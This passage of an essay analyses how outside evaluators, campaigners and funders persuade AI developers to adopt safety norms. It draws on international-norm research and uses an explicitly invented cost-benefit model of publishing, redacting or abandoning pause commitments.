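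METR's proposal for responsible scaling fits this pattern because it spread to several developers as a reasoned plan, without protests at their offices, though governments were promoting the idea by then. The face-analysis audits fit less well. The companies named in the first audit improved their products, while Amazon, which that audit had not tested, still did badly. Evidence may persuade a university administrator with little to lose but have less effect on a company that can wait until critics name it.

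### How norms spread among governments

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a three-stage life cycle for norms that governments adopt even though nobody can force them to. First, committed people, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. If enough do, a cascade follows in which others join because they want to be respectable members of the group. In the last stage, officials follow the norm out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

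Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely came before about a third of states had accepted a norm. About 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and roughly twice as many signed the treaty that December. Governments usually need pressure from their own citizens to accept a norm before the tipping point, but may accept it without that pressure afterward. Finnemore and Sikkink also argued that some states matter more than others because a norm cannot achieve its purpose if they refuse it.

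Safety policies have followed the first two stages fairly closely. METR acted as the norm entrepreneur, three leading developers adopted policies, and at Seoul many more companies promised to do the same. But because only a few developers build the most advanced models, it is more useful to ask whose refusal would defeat the norm than whether a third of all developers have adopted it. A developer can publish a safety policy whatever its rivals do, but a pause achieves little if even one leading competitor carries on. This helps explain why publication has lasted better than the promise to pause.

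In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a "boomerang pattern" in which local activists whose government ignores them send information to allies abroad, who then press that government from outside. This pressure works better when the government wants something from the outsiders or is breaking a public promise. It also helps if the campaign concerns bodily harm to vulnerable people and it is easy to see who is responsible.

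Employees of AI companies can act as the local activists. In the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, former staff supplied knowledge that outsiders lacked, and both groups could cite a promise in the company's published charter. The Hugging Face breach had an identifiable victim and a clear cause. Many of the catastrophes that worry safety researchers have not happened, so campaigners cannot yet point to a victim or a cause. A company can also stop its employees from supplying information by dismissing them.

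Money can help local groups build the strength to press for change. *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2007) examines American democracy aid to 165 countries between 1990 and 2003. It accounts for each country's existing trend and for the possibility that the United States sent money where democracy was already likely to improve. It estimates that an extra $10 million in a year raised a country's democracy score by about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale, a modest gain but several times what an average country achieved in a year.

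The result supports the idea that outside money can change an institution by strengthening the people around it, as foundations hope to do by funding evaluators. It is weaker evidence of what a similar sum would achieve at an AI company. Researchers could compare many countries that received different amounts of democracy aid over many years, but funders of AI safety have given most of their money to groups that deal with the same few developers, which leaves fewer cases to compare.

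### Money and shaming that backfire

Governments may also react by cutting off the money. *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), by Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign funding of nonprofits between 1993 and 2012. Countries were more likely to pass such a law when they received more foreign aid, especially after closely contested elections. Dupuy and colleagues argued that governments knew these laws would damage their reputations but passed them because they believed foreign money was helping their opponents.

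OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics resemble this reaction, although OpenAI cannot make the funding illegal and issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit. The comparison suggests that funders should expect a reaction when their grantees become effective, and should decide beforehand what they will disclose and who will pay for lawyers.

Public criticism can also make its target more resistant to change. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argued that the effect of criticising a government's human rights record depends on who does it. Her evidence includes governments' reviews of one another's records at the United Nations. Governments criticise rivals more readily than friends, but they are more likely to listen to friends, because they value the relationship. A rival's criticism is easy to dismiss as an attack, and leaders can win support at home by defying it.

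AI companies have shown both reactions. OpenAI treated campaigners as possible agents of Musk, and when the board removed Altman in 2023, most employees took his side. METR, by contrast, gained access to the company partly because it had worked with OpenAI for years. Terman's argument also suggests that the people a company is most willing to hear have the most to lose by criticising it. METR has acknowledged this pressure.

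### Six conditions, checked against the AI cases

Together, these studies and the AI cases suggest six conditions that may make a developer more likely to adopt an outsider's proposal, though not all of the AI cases fit them.

| Condition | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Allies inside the company | Anthropic's leaders already shared METR's concerns when they adopted its framework. | Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team. |
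| Low cost of compliance | OpenAI patched flaws in its monitoring system, but companies have rarely delayed releases. | Google gave up a Pentagon contract after employees protested. |
| A credible and open funder | METR takes no payment from AI companies and has gained access to several. | OpenAI admitted Redwood, which depends heavily on a funder with close ties to Anthropic. |
| A rival who moves first | Altman promised to admit evaluators on the day Amodei did. | xAI did not join its rivals in answering the 2026 safety survey. |
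| A recent incident | OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation within days of disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach. | Anthropic adopted its first safety policy without a comparable incident. |
| Little exposure to lawsuits | California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. | OpenAI cited independent reports in its defence, so a lawsuit can also make evaluation useful. |

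The most consistent evidence is that outside influence works when the change is easy for the developer to make. This helps explain why companies corrected face-analysis software quickly, why OpenAI made its patches and why Anthropic dropped its pledge. Maven is less of an exception than it first seems, because Google's employees could also make it hard for the company to keep the contract.

Outside influence depends on allies inside, and more on their authority than their number, as both Pugwash and METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest. Google's researchers could influence what colleagues thought but could not prevent their own removal. According to the German study, outsiders can also help by weakening an opponent's position, even when they win no new allies.

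The evidence about funders is weaker. Openness protects a group from accusations of hiding something, but developers have chosen evaluators mainly for their skills. An incident or a rival's promise seems to affect when a developer offers access more than the terms of that access, since OpenAI pledged access quickly in September 2026 but in November granted much less than it had pledged.

Conditions derived from a handful of cases will fit those same cases fairly well. Incidents, rival promises and threats of lawsuits also tend to occur together, as they did in autumn 2026, which makes their effects hard to separate. Funders or researchers could test the conditions more fairly by predicting, before a proposal reaches several developers, which developers will accept it and why.

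### A developer's choice in invented numbers

A simple rule can show how the conditions interact. Suppose a developer accepts a norm if

R + S + K > D + E

where R is the gain in reputation, S the gain in staff loyalty, K the useful knowledge the company gets, D the cost of delay, and E its exposure to lawsuits, leaks and bad publicity. Reputation includes any damage the company avoids by not refusing.

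Imagine that the developer is deciding whether to let outsiders test its internal models. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | R | S | K | D | E | Gains minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private review | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | +2 |
| Full publication | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 | +1 |
| Publication with narrow redactions | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | +4 |
| Publication with broad redactions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | +2 |

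If the findings are public, customers and employees can credit the company for accepting scrutiny, so R rises from 1 to 6. But competitors, reporters and lawyers can also read them, so E rises from 2 to 9. Overall, the company gains slightly less than it would from a private review.

Redaction rights reduce exposure, but they also reduce credibility. Narrow rights, which let the developer remove trade secrets but not embarrassing conclusions, cut E from 9 to 5 and preserve most of the reputational gain. Broad rights cut E further, to 3, but readers no longer know whether the developer has removed the worst findings, so R falls to 2. With these numbers, the developer does best with narrow rights, and the public also learns more than it would under broad ones.

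That agreement between the company's interests and the public's is fragile. If a new lawsuit doubles E in every row, full publication drops to −8, both kinds of redacted publication drop to −1, and private review breaks even. The developer then has no reason to publish anything, although the public may have become more interested in what evaluators would find. Courts or lawmakers could change this by treating good-faith disclosure more leniently. They could also penalize concealment more heavily, which would give the company more reason to accept.

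The rule also explains why a company may adopt a norm and later abandon it, even if everyone there was sincere. A company that promises to pause gains reputation immediately, while the delay comes later, if at all. Suppose it expects R, S and K to total 8, with D at 1 and E at 2. The balance is +5, so it makes the promise. Two years later a rival is close behind, and a pause would raise D to 10. If nothing else has changed, the balance is now −4, so the company reverses its choice.

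A developer can also decouple, which means adopting a norm publicly without following it. Suppose this empty promise gains the developer 4 points in reputation and 1 in staff loyalty, loses it 2 through exposure, and has no effect on knowledge or delay, for a balance of +3. Publication with narrow redactions is still better at +4, but if its delay penalty rises from 3 to 5, its balance falls to +2 and the empty promise becomes the better option for the developer. If evaluators can check the promise, its reputation gain might fall to 0 and its exposure penalty might rise to 4, for a balance of −3. Outsiders therefore influence a developer partly by making it harder to benefit from a norm it does not follow.

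Real companies do not add up points, and their leaders disagree about each number. A security team may see mostly exposure, while researchers see mostly knowledge. Outsiders may change a decision by affecting which group wins the argument, as the German drug companies illustrate. Leaders may also accept a norm because they think it is right, without calculating how it benefits the company.

### Where the comparison fails

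AI companies can hire, fund or replace their critics, which most targets in these studies could not easily do. Developers hire many researchers who trained on philanthropic grants. The OpenAI Foundation funded PICO California, a critical group, without controlling it. Evaluators need a developer's permission to see its internal models, so the developer can replace an unwelcome evaluator with a friendlier one. By contrast, the students who campaigned against Russell Athletic did not need the company's permission to speak to its former workers.

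Unlike a government, a company cannot ban an organisation, close the country to foreign money or imprison a campaigner to resist outside influence. A researcher it dismisses can join a rival or an outside group within weeks and bring their experience with them. Developers also compete for a small number of skilled people, which gives employees more influence over their company than most citizens of an authoritarian state have over their government.

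Competition is the largest difference between AI development and these earlier cases. A government that accepts a human rights norm rarely risks losing most of its citizens to a neighbour as a result, but an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that doesn't. The boycotted companies and German drug makers also had competitors, but Boehringer Mannheim didn't expect a competitor's new medicine to make all medicines more dangerous. Some AI developers believe their rivals' models could create a comparably widespread danger, and they use that belief to justify continuing their own work. An outsider who wants a developer to accept a costly delay therefore has to persuade its competitors as well, or find someone with the power to make them all delay.
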